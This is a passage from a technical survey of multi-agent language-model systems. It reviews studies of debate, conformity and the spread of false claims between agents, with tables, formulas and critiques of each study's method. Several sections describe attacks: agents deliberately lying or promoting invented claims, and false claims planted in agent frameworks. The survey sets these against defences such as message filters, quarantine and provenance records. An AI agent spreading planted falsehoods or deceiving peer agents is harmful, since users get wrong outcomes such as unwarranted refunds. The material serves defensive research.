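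Another tempting remedy is to let the agents talk but undo the changes that make their answers worse. Hu's objection, mentioned in the previous section, is that such a filter would have to know who was right to begin with. Any score that separates harmful changes from beneficial ones would also separate right original answers from wrong ones. (Hu counts a change from one wrong answer to another as beneficial, although it fixes nothing.)

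Such a filter can only work as well as a model's own signals predict whether its answer was right. Hu measures this with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Across six model families, the best signals reached 0.64 to 0.89, averaging about 0.72.

Every filter Hu tried had this limit. A confidence threshold blocked about 95% of the harmful changes, but it also blocked most of the beneficial ones. A classifier that read the models' stated reasons for changing scored 0.46, no better than guessing. Altering a model's internal activations along the direction associated with correctness changed how often the model revised its answers, but in the usable range harmful and beneficial changes rose and fell together.

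Because of this limit, a group's outcome depends mainly on whether most of its agents start out right. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, groups reached a correct consensus 71% to 100% of the time when most agents began right, but at most 32% of the time when most began wrong. Increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 didn't help, and a correct minority usually lost. Hu calculates that a filter would need an AUROC of about 0.96 to prevent the collapse.

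The logical step is sound but nearly true by definition, so the conclusion depends on the measurements. In Hu's main experiments, an agent sees only how many peers chose each answer, and sometimes their average confidence, but not their arguments or evidence. The experiments therefore measure the effect of social pressure, whereas in a real debate an agent can also learn of a reason it hadn't considered.

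### Studies in which exchange helped

Becker and colleagues found that groups improved even when most agents started with a false passage in their contexts, which seems to contradict Hu. The errors probably had different causes. Becker's models could often have answered correctly without the passage, so a peer's argument could lead them back to the right answer. The agents in Hu's groups tended to share a misconception from the start.

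*HCP-MAD* (2026) is a harder test of Hu's argument. It compares a standard debate with a new design on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions.

| Share of all answers | Standard debate | HCP-MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from right to wrong | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Right before the exchange | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| Right after the exchange | 72.9% | 86.3% |

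Standard debate and HCP-MAD each repaired about a third of the wrong answers, but standard debate spoiled 18% of the right ones and HCP-MAD only 1.4%. Because about 82% of the answers were right at the start, the condition from the section on revision requires the repair rate to be at least 4.5 times the spoiling rate, and in standard debate it was less than twice the spoiling rate.

HCP-MAD thus cut harmful changes by more than 90% without losing beneficial ones. This doesn't contradict Hu's view that such a selective filter is very hard to build, because Hu's limit applies to filters that sort changes afterward using the model's own signals. HCP-MAD alters the exchange itself and, as its full title indicates, uses a heterogeneous group, so each agent can learn something that it couldn't get from its own confidence. Hu also found that a unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many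 harmful changes as a divided one. But mixing models doesn't guarantee better results, since Hu's mixed groups scored below their best member in every run on TruthfulQA.

Agents can have better exchanges even when they all use the same model. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a step in which each agent advises another on that agent's specific reasoning before it revises its answer. With one model in all roles, this raised the accuracy of the majority answer by an average of 3.5 points over standard debate on three tests. This result doesn't show that the method beats a vote without discussion, which Becker's results suggest is the harder baseline.

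### When each agent holds part of the evidence

In all these tests, every agent could in principle answer alone. In a working system, one agent may have the receipt and another the warranty, and voting can't combine documents the agents haven't shared. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 120 short stories about an object that people move from place to place.

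In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle and back to the pantry. Five agents each see only part of this. Hannah sees the last two moves and Lucas sees only the last one, and none of the agents knows where their observations fit in the sequence. Together, the observations are enough to work out where the turnip ends up.

The agents first judged alone, then read each other's testimony, then held three rounds of discussion. They could answer "unknown" at any stage. In a second version of each story, one agent that had seen the last move lied about it. Hannah, for example, would invent a further move back to the bottle. Yan and colleagues ran both versions with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5, and counted a majority when at least three of the other four agents agreed.

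Before the agents communicated, no group had a correct majority. After an honest exchange, 72.5% of groups did. When one agent was deceptive, only 14.2% did, and the rest split about equally between a majority for the false location and no agreement.

The agents gained most from reading the testimony. In the honest version, about 62% of groups had a correct majority after reading it, and three rounds of discussion added only 11 points. In the deceptive version, discussion raised the share of groups with a correct majority by about 2 points and the share with a false majority by about 16. A builder could have the agents share their evidence and then vote without discussion, which would keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the shift toward the false answer.

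By the last round, the three agents without a key observation accepted the deceiver's testimony in 71% of their statements and the honest witness's in 25%. Becker and colleagues found no such advantage for false information. This may be because Becker's agents could compare a claim with what they already knew, whereas an agent that wasn't in the room can't know whether someone moved the turnip again. The shop's agents also can't check claims against what they already know.

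Removing the deceiver didn't undo the damage. In a further test with GPT-5.5, one key witness left before the discussion. When it left without testifying, the other agents still reached a correct majority in 93 of 120 stories. When it testified falsely before leaving, they did so in only about 37. The missing testimony did little harm because the other agents had enough evidence without it, but false testimony kept circulating among the honest agents. A system that shuts down a faulty agent must therefore also deal with the claims that agent made.

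Yan and colleagues also added three observers that, like the verifier, had no evidence of their own. When the observers spoke after each round, false majorities fell by 90%, but correct majorities became rarer too, so the observers produced doubt rather than correct answers. Even without evidence, they changed the outcome considerably by speaking during the discussion, which lends some support to Becker's explanation about timing.

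### An advocate, a skeptic and an arbitrator

Eze's VerifyAgent gives the agents opposing jobs so that they don't simply agree. It checks research hypotheses against published abstracts and keeps a list of claims, each marked as supported, contested, refuted or unknown. A supported claim must have a short passage copied from a source. The *advocate* looks for evidence to support more claims, while the *skeptic* attacks those already marked as supported. The two work separately, and an *arbitrator* reads both arguments and updates the list.

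The roles all use one model, so their arguments can end up alike. VerifyAgent embeds each side's claims and runs both roles again if the average embeddings have a similarity above 0.85. Across 40 hypotheses, the final similarity averaged 0.852, compared with 0.918 for a debate between agents with identical instructions. This is a clear improvement, but the average is still about at the threshold for rerunning the roles.

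The system repeats the procedure until the list stops changing. If $m$ claims changed their status or their confidence by more than 0.10, and the longer of the old and new lists has $n$ claims, the program calculates

$$\Delta B = \frac{m}{n}$$

and stops when the result is below 0.10. It matches claims by their exact wording, so a reworded claim doesn't count as changed. This could cause trouble in the shop. If the warranty text arrived and led the arbitrator to rewrite every claim, $\Delta B$ would be zero, and the system would stop just after learning the decisive fact.

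Eze had no reference answers for the hypotheses, so the reported results provide little evidence about accuracy. VerifyAgent marked 22.0% of claims as contested, compared with 15.4% for the symmetric debate, but a single critic marked 20.1%. In an entailment-based audit, VerifyAgent's hallucination rate was 21.7% and the single critic's was 25.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61).

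The stopping rule used fewer than half as many model calls as three fixed rounds, but in 77.5% of runs it stopped while more than 30% of the claims were still unresolved. The test setup contributed to this, because VerifyAgent asks a person clarifying questions between rounds and in the test was always told that no further context was available. With no new information, 36 of the 40 runs stopped after one round. Three fixed rounds left too many claims unresolved in 85% of runs, so repeating the argument without new evidence didn't help either.

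The rule about copied passages is probably more useful to the shop than the roles, because it would block the sentence about water damage no matter what the advocate argued.

### Interrupting a false explanation

Long wrong answers can be especially influential. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes a math problem on which agents with a wrong answer wrote much longer solutions than those with the right one. As the debate went on, more agents adopted the wrong answer and its longer reasoning. Across the problem set, wrong answers were consistently longer than right ones, and accuracy fell over the rounds.

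In *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate*, Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues (2026) try to stop such explanations early. The speaking agent writes a whole message, but the system reveals it one sentence at a time. After each sentence, every listener states its current answer, whether it wants to interrupt, and how urgently, on a scale from 0 to 9. The most urgent interrupter speaks next, and the system discards the rest of the original message. If nobody interrupts, the speaker continues. The debate ends after 500 tokens of public speech, and the majority answer wins.

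Kimura and colleagues tested this on 1,000 MMLU questions with three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, whose starting answers they assigned. In the comparison designs, agents spoke whole messages, either in a fixed order or in order of urgency. The last column shows the result of a silent vote, which they don't report but which follows from the assigned answers.

| Starting answers | Fixed order | Order by urgency | Interruptible | Silent vote |
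|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three right | 37.2% | 43.7% | 49.5% | 0% |
| Two of three right | 68.7% | 73.8% | 79.2% | 100% |

Interruptible debate was the best of the three debate designs in both cases. When one agent started with the right answer, 15.2% of interruptions led a listener to correct its answer, and 7.1% led a listener to abandon a right answer. Early interruptions worked best. After about 300 tokens, interruptions by agents with wrong answers were sometimes more successful than those by agents with right answers.

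When two of the three agents started out right, however, every form of debate did worse than no debate. Whether the exchange pays off therefore depends on how often the majority is right at the start. If that share is $x$ among questions on which the agents disagree, interruptible debate beats the silent vote when

$$0.792x + 0.495(1-x) > x$$

which means that $x$ must be below about 0.70. For the fixed order, the limit is 0.54. Kimura and colleagues chose questions on which the model gave both right and wrong answers at least twice in five attempts, so a right majority was far from certain and interruption had a good chance to help. On easier questions, a builder would do better to count the first answers and skip the debate.

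## Tracking claims between agents and blocking them

Verification prompts, critics and debates all act on what an agent writes or thinks. A system can also act on the messages between agents, after one sends a claim and before another reads it. Whether such a check is worthwhile depends partly on how far the claim would spread without it.

### A model of how a claim spreads

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model from epidemiology to track a single false claim through a network of agents, in which an arrow runs from agent $j$ to agent $i$ if $i$ reads what $j$ writes. An agent has adopted the claim if its output implies the claim or if its conclusion depends on it. The second condition covers a claims agent that goes straight to the refund amount without mentioning the warranty.

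Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim at round $t$. One round later it is

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta\, a_{ij}\, s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first term covers agents that already hold the claim. The recovery rate $\delta$ is the probability that such an agent drops it in a given round, because it forgets the claim, corrects itself or learns that the claim is false. The second term covers agents that don't yet hold it. The value of $a_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ reads $j$ and 0 otherwise, and the transmission rate $\beta$ is the probability that one agent holding the claim passes it to one reader in a given round. The product is the probability that every attempt fails. With $\beta = 0.2$, an agent that reads three agents holding the claim adopts it with probability $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%.

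While few agents hold the claim, the attempts hardly overlap, and the equation simplifies. The spread then multiplies each round by roughly

$$1-\delta+\beta\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the *spectral radius* of the network, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix of arrows. The claim grows at first if this factor exceeds 1, which means $\beta\rho > \delta$.

The spectral radius $\rho$ measures how quickly the number of routes through the network multiplies with each step. When four agents all read each other, every route can continue to three others, so $\rho = 3$. In a two-way star of four, a central agent exchanges messages with three others that don't read each other. A route from the center can go to any of the three but must then return, so the number of routes triples every two steps, and $\rho = \sqrt{3}$. In a one-way chain, every route ends at the last agent, so $\rho = 0$.

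| Network of four agents | $\rho$ | $\beta\rho$ with $\beta = 0.2$ | Factor per round with $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Two-way star | 1.73 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

With these rates, a claim grows in the first network and dies out in the other two. A filter that halves $\beta$ would make it die out in the first as well, since $0.1 \times 3$ is less than 0.5. Solving the full equation for the fully connected network shows that the claim levels off when each agent holds it about 14% of the time, so growth doesn't mean that every agent ends up convinced.

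### Why a chain is not safe

A claim can still spread when the radius is zero. In a chain, the second agent adopts the first agent's claim with probability $\beta$, the third can adopt it from the second, and so on. The criterion only describes claims that keep circulating, and claims can't circulate in a chain because it has no loops.

Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds. For the one-way chain, the best-fitting values were $\beta = 0.92$ and $\delta = 0.005$. The resulting factor of 0.995 per round would suggest a slow decline, yet 92% of the agents had repeated the codeword by the end. The eigenvalue describes long-run behavior, but the codeword needs only four steps to reach the end of a five-agent chain. Builders whose agents work in sequence should therefore look at $\beta$ and ignore the radius.

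Similarly, when Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in each of six popular agent frameworks without a defence, it reached every agent in five of them and 89% of agents in the sixth. Two of the six ran their agents in a one-way sequence, and some assigned an agent to review the others' work.

The fitted curves are close to the measured ones, but the test was easy because each fit adjusts two parameters to match only four averages. Each fit also gives all agents the same starting probability, although only one of them had received the codeword, so it tests the average curve and not the claim's path. Copying a codeword is also different from believing a claim. No agent has a reason to correct a codeword, which may be why the fitted recovery rates are at most 0.025. If real recovery rates were that low, two agents that read each other ($\rho = 1$) would cross the threshold as soon as $\beta$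 exceeded 0.025, and the criterion would put almost every system with a loop in the same class. Xie and colleagues present the criterion as a heuristic for early analysis rather than a calibrated forecast. It's most useful for showing builders that they can lower $\beta$ by stopping claims on their way and raise $\delta$ by correcting agents that have already accepted them.

### A filter on the message path

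Xie and colleagues propose a filter that sits between the agents without changing the network. It keeps a *lineage graph*, which records every claim with its source, its time and the claims it supports or contradicts. The graph separates confirmed claims from unverified ones. Each message goes through four stages.

1. *Splitting.* GPT-4o-mini divides the message into single claims.
2. *Screening.* An entailment model compares each claim with the confirmed part of the record. A claim that follows from it is green and can pass. A claim that contradicts it is red. Anything else is yellow.
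3. *Verifying.* The cheapest mode forwards yellow claims with a tag that marks them as uncertain. The balanced mode verifies the yellow claims of agents that aggregate, summarize or decide, since many others depend on their messages. The strict mode verifies all of them, using a knowledge base and GPT-4o-mini as the adjudicator.
4. *Quarantine and rollback.* If a message contains a red claim, the filter holds back the whole message and returns it to its writer with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of attempts, it removes any claim that is still red and sends the rest.

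In the warranty dialogue, the tablet's age would be green if the receipt date is in the confirmed record. The statement about water damage would be yellow, because nothing in the record supports or contradicts it. The least resource-intensive mode would tag the statement and send it to the claims agent. The strict mode would search the knowledge base for the warranty and, if it found it, return the message to the service agent with the exclusion attached. Otherwise, it would tag the claim and let it through.

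So no mode holds back a claim merely because it lacks support. An operator that wants to block such claims would have to quarantine yellow claims too, and accept many more requests for documents.

### What the filter contained and what it cost

Xie and colleagues tested the filter on data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge, in three frameworks and with three kinds of planted claim. A run counts as contained if the planted claim doesn't affect the final output. They compared the filter with self-reflection, in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it.

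| Defence | Contained | Tokens per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 13,212 | 101 |
| Filter, cheapest mode | 89% | 20,789 | 150 |
| Filter, balanced mode | 93% | 30,947 | 179 |
| Filter, strict mode | 94% | 56,314 | 215 |

The averages don't show how much the results depended on the kind of planted claim. The agents mostly ignored one kind even without a defense, and self-reflection contained it in 85% of runs. For the other two kinds, the published containment rates average 6% for self-reflection, 86% for the filter's least resource-intensive mode and 93% for its strict mode. An agent that has just accepted a claim evidently finds little wrong with it when rechecking it.

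In the ablation runs without any defence, a task took 7,365 tokens and 41 seconds. If those runs are comparable, the mode that uses the fewest tokens nearly triples that token count, and the strict mode multiplies it by more than seven. The strict mode uses 82% more tokens than the balanced one, and its lead of about one percentage point could easily be due to chance. Verifying only the agents that many others depend on looks like the better trade-off.

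The filter was much less dependable in LangGraph, a framework in which a supervisor hands work to the other agents. The lowest containment rates there were 45.0% of runs for the strict mode and 52.5% for the balanced mode, both on general knowledge, and 20.0% for the cheapest mode, on data analysis. Surprisingly, the cheapest mode contained 82.5% of runs on general knowledge. The percentages imply 40 runs per mode, so the cheapest mode contained 33 and the strict mode 18, a gap too large to be chance. Xie and colleagues attribute the weak results to how the framework routes messages. The strict mode may also have done worse because it can promote a yellow claim to the confirmed record. If the verifier wrongly approves a planted claim, every later message that repeats it will pass as green, whereas the cheapest mode would have kept the claim out of the record.

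To find out which parts matter, Xie and colleagues removed them one at a time from the strict mode.

| Part removed | Contained | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 40.0% | 11,663 |
| Screening and verifying | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| Quarantine and rollback | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| The whole filter | 2.2% | 7,365 |

Without quarantine and rollback, the filter still found suspicious claims but didn't stop them. It then contained 3.1% of runs, hardly more than no filter at all, and used almost five times as many tokens. A builder who installs a detector and only logs or labels what it finds should expect about the same. (Cao and colleagues' result that blocking endorsement worked better than blocking injection also came from actual blocking.)

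This ablation also changes how to interpret the 89% for the mode that verifies nothing and forwards yellow claims with a tag. If tags alone achieve little, most of that mode's success must come from blocking red claims, which means that the planted claims usually contradicted something the system had already confirmed. In the shop, nothing contradicts the service agent until somebody produces the warranty, so this mode would probably do much worse there.

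The containment rate also doesn't count true claims that the filter blocked, so a filter that blocked every message would score 100%. The small entailment model that screens the claims was only 71.2% accurate on claims from real agent logs. A larger version of the same model reached 82.7% and took less time per claim (91 milliseconds against 148), so there seems to be little reason to use the small one.

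### Records that travel with a claim

A lighter approach is to attach the record to the claim and let the next agent read it. Cao and Dou passed unsupported claims through five agents in a row, using open models with four to eight billion parameters. Each agent had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next, although none received any evidence. In half the runs, an agent got only the previous agent's text. In the other half, it got a structured record listing the claim, its support status, source and evidence, and the agents that had handled it, and it had to return the same fields.

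To see how a claim changes, Cao and Dou run an entailment model in both directions between the original claim and each later version. Two-way entailment is a poor test of support, as discussed in the section on measurement, but it is suitable here because the aim is to check whether two texts have the same content.

| Class | Later version implies the original | Original implies the later version |
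|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Yes | Yes |
| Expanded | Yes | No |
| Contracted | No | Yes |
| Drifted or lost | No | No |

The fifth class, contradicted, takes precedence over the other four. "The warranty covers water damage and accidental drops" would be an expansion of the service agent's claim, and "the warranty covers some kinds of damage" would be a contraction. Cao and Dou chose the thresholds on 145 examples, which a language model labeled and a person checked.

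Their measure of added detail is the share of a message's factual units that neither the original claim nor any evidence supports:

$$\text{UDA} = \frac{\text{unsupported factual units in the message}}{\text{all factual units in the message}}$$

The table shows results for the fifth agent's messages, both averaged over the five models and for a chain that used a different model at each step.

| Fifth agent's message | Same model, text only | Same model, record | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, record |
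|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Expanded | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Added detail (UDA) | 0.311 | 0.021 | 0.590 | 0.029 |

The record almost eliminated added detail, but it also preserved the unsupported claim. With one model, the claim survived five agents in 77% of the text-only runs and 97% of the runs with a record. In the mixed chain, its survival rose from 60% to 96%. These figures count both equivalent and expanded versions, since both still contain the original claim. Some of the contradictions that the record prevented may have been corrections. Cao and Dou say that their framework neither verifies nor blocks claims. They also didn't test whether an agent at the end of the chain would refuse to act on a claim marked as unsupported, and the filter's ablation gives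 little reason to assume that it would.

The experiment can't show which part of the record helped. An agent that must return a claim in a labeled field of a form may copy it, whereas one that has to write a summary will rephrase it. Running the same form with only the claim in it would separate the effect of the form from the effect of the other information in it.

Mistral, the fourth model in the mixed chain, returned all the record's fields correctly in only 64.6% of cases. Asking a model to copy the record is also unnecessary, because ordinary software can keep it outside the conversation and add each agent's name as the message passes. The model then has to copy only the claim.

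### Choosing which messages to check

Checking every message takes a lot of computation, so a system with many agents can check only some of them. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025) describes ARGUS, a defence that puts a correcting agent on a fixed number of the channels between agents and moves it after each round.

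Before the first round, ARGUS has no messages to analyze, so it chooses channels based on the network's structure. It scores each channel by the share of shortest routes between pairs of agents that run through it, and prioritizes each agent's highest-scoring outgoing channel. The correcting agent then reads the messages on the chosen channels sentence by sentence, compares them with its own knowledge, and rewrites what it considers false. It also notes the apparent goal of the false statements. For the next round, a channel's score depends on its position in the network, the number of messages it carried, and how closely any of them resembled the suspected goal.

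Li and colleagues planted false claims in 108 tasks, using three methods, and ran the tasks with four models. A judge scored how far the final output agreed with the aim of the planted claims, on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper calls this measure misinformation toxicity. The scores below are averages over the models and planting methods.

| Defence | Toxicity | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 70.8% |
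| Agents check themselves | 4.4 | 72.2% |
| Cutting the channels of suspect agents | 3.9 | 70.7% |
| ARGUS | 3.4 | 78.0% |

The paper gives two figures for the reduction in toxicity, 28.17% in the abstract and 38.24% in the introduction. The first is the average of the reductions for the three ways of planting claims. Li and colleagues don't explain the second, but a calculation from their scores comes very close to it. The system scores 4.71 with planted claims and 1.28 without them, so the planted claims account for $4.71 - 1.28 = 3.43$ points. ARGUS removes 1.31 points, which is 28% of the whole score and 38% of the part caused by planted claims. Either way, most of the damage remains. The stated gain of about 10% in completed tasks is also relative, and amounts to roughly seven percentage points.

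Moving the correcting agent between channels accounted for about 70% of the method's benefit in the ablation. Toxicity fell from 4.68 to 3.40 with the full method, but only to 4.30 when the agent stayed on its first channels. Giving the agent the true facts lowered toxicity only a little further, to 3.21. Much of the harm remained even then, presumably because false claims reach other agents through channels the correcting agent isn't watching, or because the other agents don't accept the corrections.

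ARGUS only addresses claims that contradict what the model has learned, so the shop would have to give the correcting agent the warranty text. With two agents and two channels, the correcting agent wouldn't need to choose where to look, but in a system with a dozen agents it would.

### Checking before the claim changes form

In a chain of agents, choosing where to check for errors also means choosing when. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that write financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks the text for consistency without seeing the filings. After the researcher's step, a program altered 346 figures across 140 questions. Two detectors then looked for the errors at each stage. GPT-4o judged by plausibility alone,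 while a simple program compared the numbers with reference values.

| Text checked | GPT-4o | Comparison with reference values |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Suppose a cost of $63.1 billion is misreported as $71.2 billion. At this first stage, anyone with the filing can see the mistake. The analyst then uses the wrong figure to calculate a growth rate of 8.3%, which appears in no filing, and the writer attributes the growth to supply problems. A checker now has to reverse the calculation to find the error. The warranty claim changes in a similar way, from a statement about a document in turn 2 to a promise of money by turn 4.

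In another experiment by Singh and Pawar, the altered figure survived in 60.7% of cases when the chain had no checks, 58.4% when it had one check at the end, and 16.2% when it had a check at each of the three handoffs. They conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a system verifies at all.

That comparison favors the handoff checks, because they passed corrections on to the next agent, while the check at the end could only record errors. Since the end check couldn't change the text, the 2.3-point difference between the first two chains must come from variation between runs. A fairer comparison would use an end check that could send the report back for correction. Based on the figures in the table, such a check might find around two thirds of the errors. The handoff checks also had the reference values, including the researcher's output from before the alteration,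 which no working system has.

Singh and Pawar also understate how well the later gates work. The three gates flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the altered figures, so they conclude that nearly 90% of errors go undetected at the last handoff and that a gate there isn't worthwhile. But these are percentages of all 346 altered figures, of which 96.8%, 70.2% and 24.6% were still in the text before the first, second and third gates. If each gate flagged only figures that were still there, it caught about 78%, 74% and 43% of them, a much smaller decline than the reported percentages suggest.

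The paper's formula for longer chains has the same flaw. It multiplies the three escape rates as if the gates worked independently, which predicts that 10.6% of the altered figures would escape all three. The actual share was 23.1%, because the second and third gates caught almost nothing that the first had missed.

There is still a case for checking early despite these objections, since both detectors did best on the raw figures. Some of Cao and Dou's results also support it. In their text-only chains with a single model, about two thirds of the added detail was already there after the first agent. In their mixed chain, however, most of the added detail appeared at the fourth agent, so this pattern can't be relied on.

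The gate results also confirm that flagging isn't enough. The first gate flagged 75.4% of the altered figures, but the share still present in the analyst's message fell by only 27 percentage points. In about a third of the cases caught across all the gates, the next agent dropped the wrong number without replacing it with the right one. Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for the gated chain's lower quality rating, 3.93 out of 5 compared with 4.44 for the chain with an end check. But the chain without checks got 4.16, so more than half of that difference may also be variation between runs.

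### Corrections that arrive late

A check takes time, and the agents may carry on in the meantime. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asks whether a late correction can make matters worse. The model treats an agent's belief as a number, such as an estimate of the refund owed, and follows its error $e$. In the simplest case, each correction removes a share $g$ of the error as it stood $d$ rounds earlier:

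$$e_{t+1} = e_t - g\,e_{t-d}$$

Suppose the estimate is $100 too high and the delay is two rounds. With $g = 0.8$, the first correction reduces the error to $20. The next two corrections still respond to the old $100 error, so they push the current error to −$60 and then −$140. A few rounds later it is above $200. The agents are correcting an error they have already corrected, and each swing is larger than the last.

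With $g = 0.3$, the estimate overshoots slightly and settles down. The limit for a stable result is

$$g < 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{4d+2}\right)$$

which is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.62 for two and 0.45 for three. The later a correction arrives, the gentler it has to be. Itkin proves this for a linear model of a whole network, in which agents also move towards each other's beliefs, and the simplest case above is the limit where that pull vanishes.

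The evidence from actual language models is thin. In discussions about numerical estimates, where a program calculated the corrections, five of six models showed more variable errors with the longer delay, though Itkin describes that analysis as exploratory. A second study with 400 factual questions was inconclusive about whether the longer delay made errors more or less variable, largely because the models often declined to answer. The proof also doesn't directly apply to claims that are either true or false, since an agent can't overshoot the truth about whether the warranty covers water damage.

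Still, the risk is real for prices, dates and quantities, and it's easy to guard against. A correction should identify the message and the value that it corrects, so that an agent that has since changed the value can ignore the correction.

For claims of every kind, a later correction has more contaminated work to undo. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second, fourth or sixth step of a task, the agents had already produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated work, respectively. This increase is almost true by definition.

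### Trusting some agents less

A system can also restrict agents instead of messages. Jamshidi's study of collective hallucination combines three measures. An outside verifier checks each agent's claims. An agent's weight in the final vote falls as its share $H$ of hallucinated claims rises, according to $w = 1/(1+\lambda H)$, where $\lambda$ sets the severity of the penalty. The system also excludes any agent whose share exceeds a threshold.

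With six agents from three model families and five rounds of discussion, the hallucination rate fell from 11.8% to 7.2%, and accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.7%. Verification alone lowered the hallucination rate the most, to 8.9%, compared with 9.7% for the weights alone and 10.4% for shutting agents out alone. A stricter threshold reduced the rate further, to 6.1%, but disabled almost two of the six agents on average, and accuracy fell to 84.1%.

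The verifier's own errors set a clear limit. Jamshidi deliberately corrupted a share of its verdicts.

| Corrupted verdicts | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2% |
| 10% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 10.1% |
| 30% | 11.9% |
| 40% | 14.2% |

At 30%, the defence was no better than having none, and at 40% it did harm. The entailment model that Faujdar and Kadvani tested on dialogue responses was wrong about 36% of the time. (Random corruption isn't quite the same as a verifier's natural errors, but the comparison should worry anyone who plans to use such a model untested.)

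Even with the full defence, agents hallucinated 8% more in the last round than in the first, so the defence slowed the growth without reversing it. Jamshidi still describes the spread as under control, based on a calculated "reproduction number" of 0.81, where values below 1 are supposed to mean decline. The tables are also inconsistent in places. The rate with the full defence is 7.2% in one table and 8.1% in another, so small differences between configurations don't mean much.

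### Claims that outlive their source

Shutting out an agent works better in Jamshidi's system than it would in most, because each agent there reads only what its neighbors wrote in the previous round. A disabled agent's claims therefore disappear unless another agent repeats them. Yan and colleagues found that false testimony kept circulating after the agent that gave it had left. Agents with memories and shared documents have more places to store such testimony.

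In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied groups of six agents in which one promotes an invented claim and the other five have no instruction to favor it. All six exchange messages, keep private notes and search a small simulated web, where an agent that accepts the claim publishes an article supporting it. When asked directly, the ten models accepted at most 9.1% of the 540 claims. After ten rounds, acceptance ranged from about 34% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Qwen3-32B, and larger models weren't consistently more resistant.

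Yu and colleagues removed the promoter after five rounds. The notes and articles were enough to sustain the belief over the next five, with acceptance changing by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility.

They also compared four remedies. Two applied from the start, and two began after the promoter had left.

| Remedy | Agents accepting the claim | Claims accepted by all five |
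|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| Labels marking the original web pages as official | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Articles refuting the claim | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction sent to every agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The labels had little chance of helping because the official pages covered related topics and didn't mention the invented thing. Even an agent that trusted them completely would have found no evidence against the claim. The refuting articles supplied that evidence, but an agent had to find them among the search results. A correction sent to every agent didn't depend on a search and worked best by far, though more than a quarter of the agents continued to accept the claim.

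The starting rate of 84.4% is for Qwen3-8B, a small model, so the effects may differ for a stronger one. The comparison also mixes timing with content, because the two early remedies were general and the two late ones addressed the particular claim. It doesn't show that correcting is better than preventing, since it didn't include an early check of the specific claim.

A provenance record makes a targeted correction easier, because it shows who needs one. Suppose the shop finds its printed warranty an hour after turn 4. The record shows that the claim about water damage came from the service agent without a source, that the claims agent relied on it for the refund, and that the system saved it as a note. The shop can then delete the note, send the exclusion to both agents, and reopen the refund decision. It also has to write to the customer, who has the claim in her inbox.

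## Comparing methods at equal cost

Most of the methods described so far beat a single unchecked reply, but nearly all of them also use several times as much computation, which can improve results by itself. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies of multi-agent systems for this effect. A group of agents beat a single direct answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the lead disappeared against a stronger baseline that combined several independent samples.

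Averaged across all comparisons, the groups were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than sampled or budget-matched baselines. Six of the nine studies were skeptical audits, so this average may not hold for multi-agent systems in general.

### Five kinds of cost

The simplest way to compare how much computation methods use is to count model calls, but calls differ in size. A judge that compares eight candidates makes one call, but its prompt contains the conversation and all eight replies. Counting tokens captures this difference. The monetary cost also depends on each model's prices, which are usually higher for output than for input. Waiting time depends on which calls can run at the same time. Training is done once, so the more turns the system handles, the less training adds to the cost of each turn.

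A *matched budget* gives every method the same number of calls or tokens. A shared upper limit isn't enough, because methods can use very different shares of it. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, allowed voting and debate the same 960 output tokens per question. On questions that take several steps, voting used a median of 26 to 117 tokens, depending on the model, and debate used 422 to 518.

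Requested reasoning budgets are unreliable too. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found that the visible reasoning of a single Gemini 2.5 agent leveled off well below the requested budget. Several agents sharing the same budget wrote more because they made more calls. Testers should therefore log what each method actually used.

### Parallel and sequential calls

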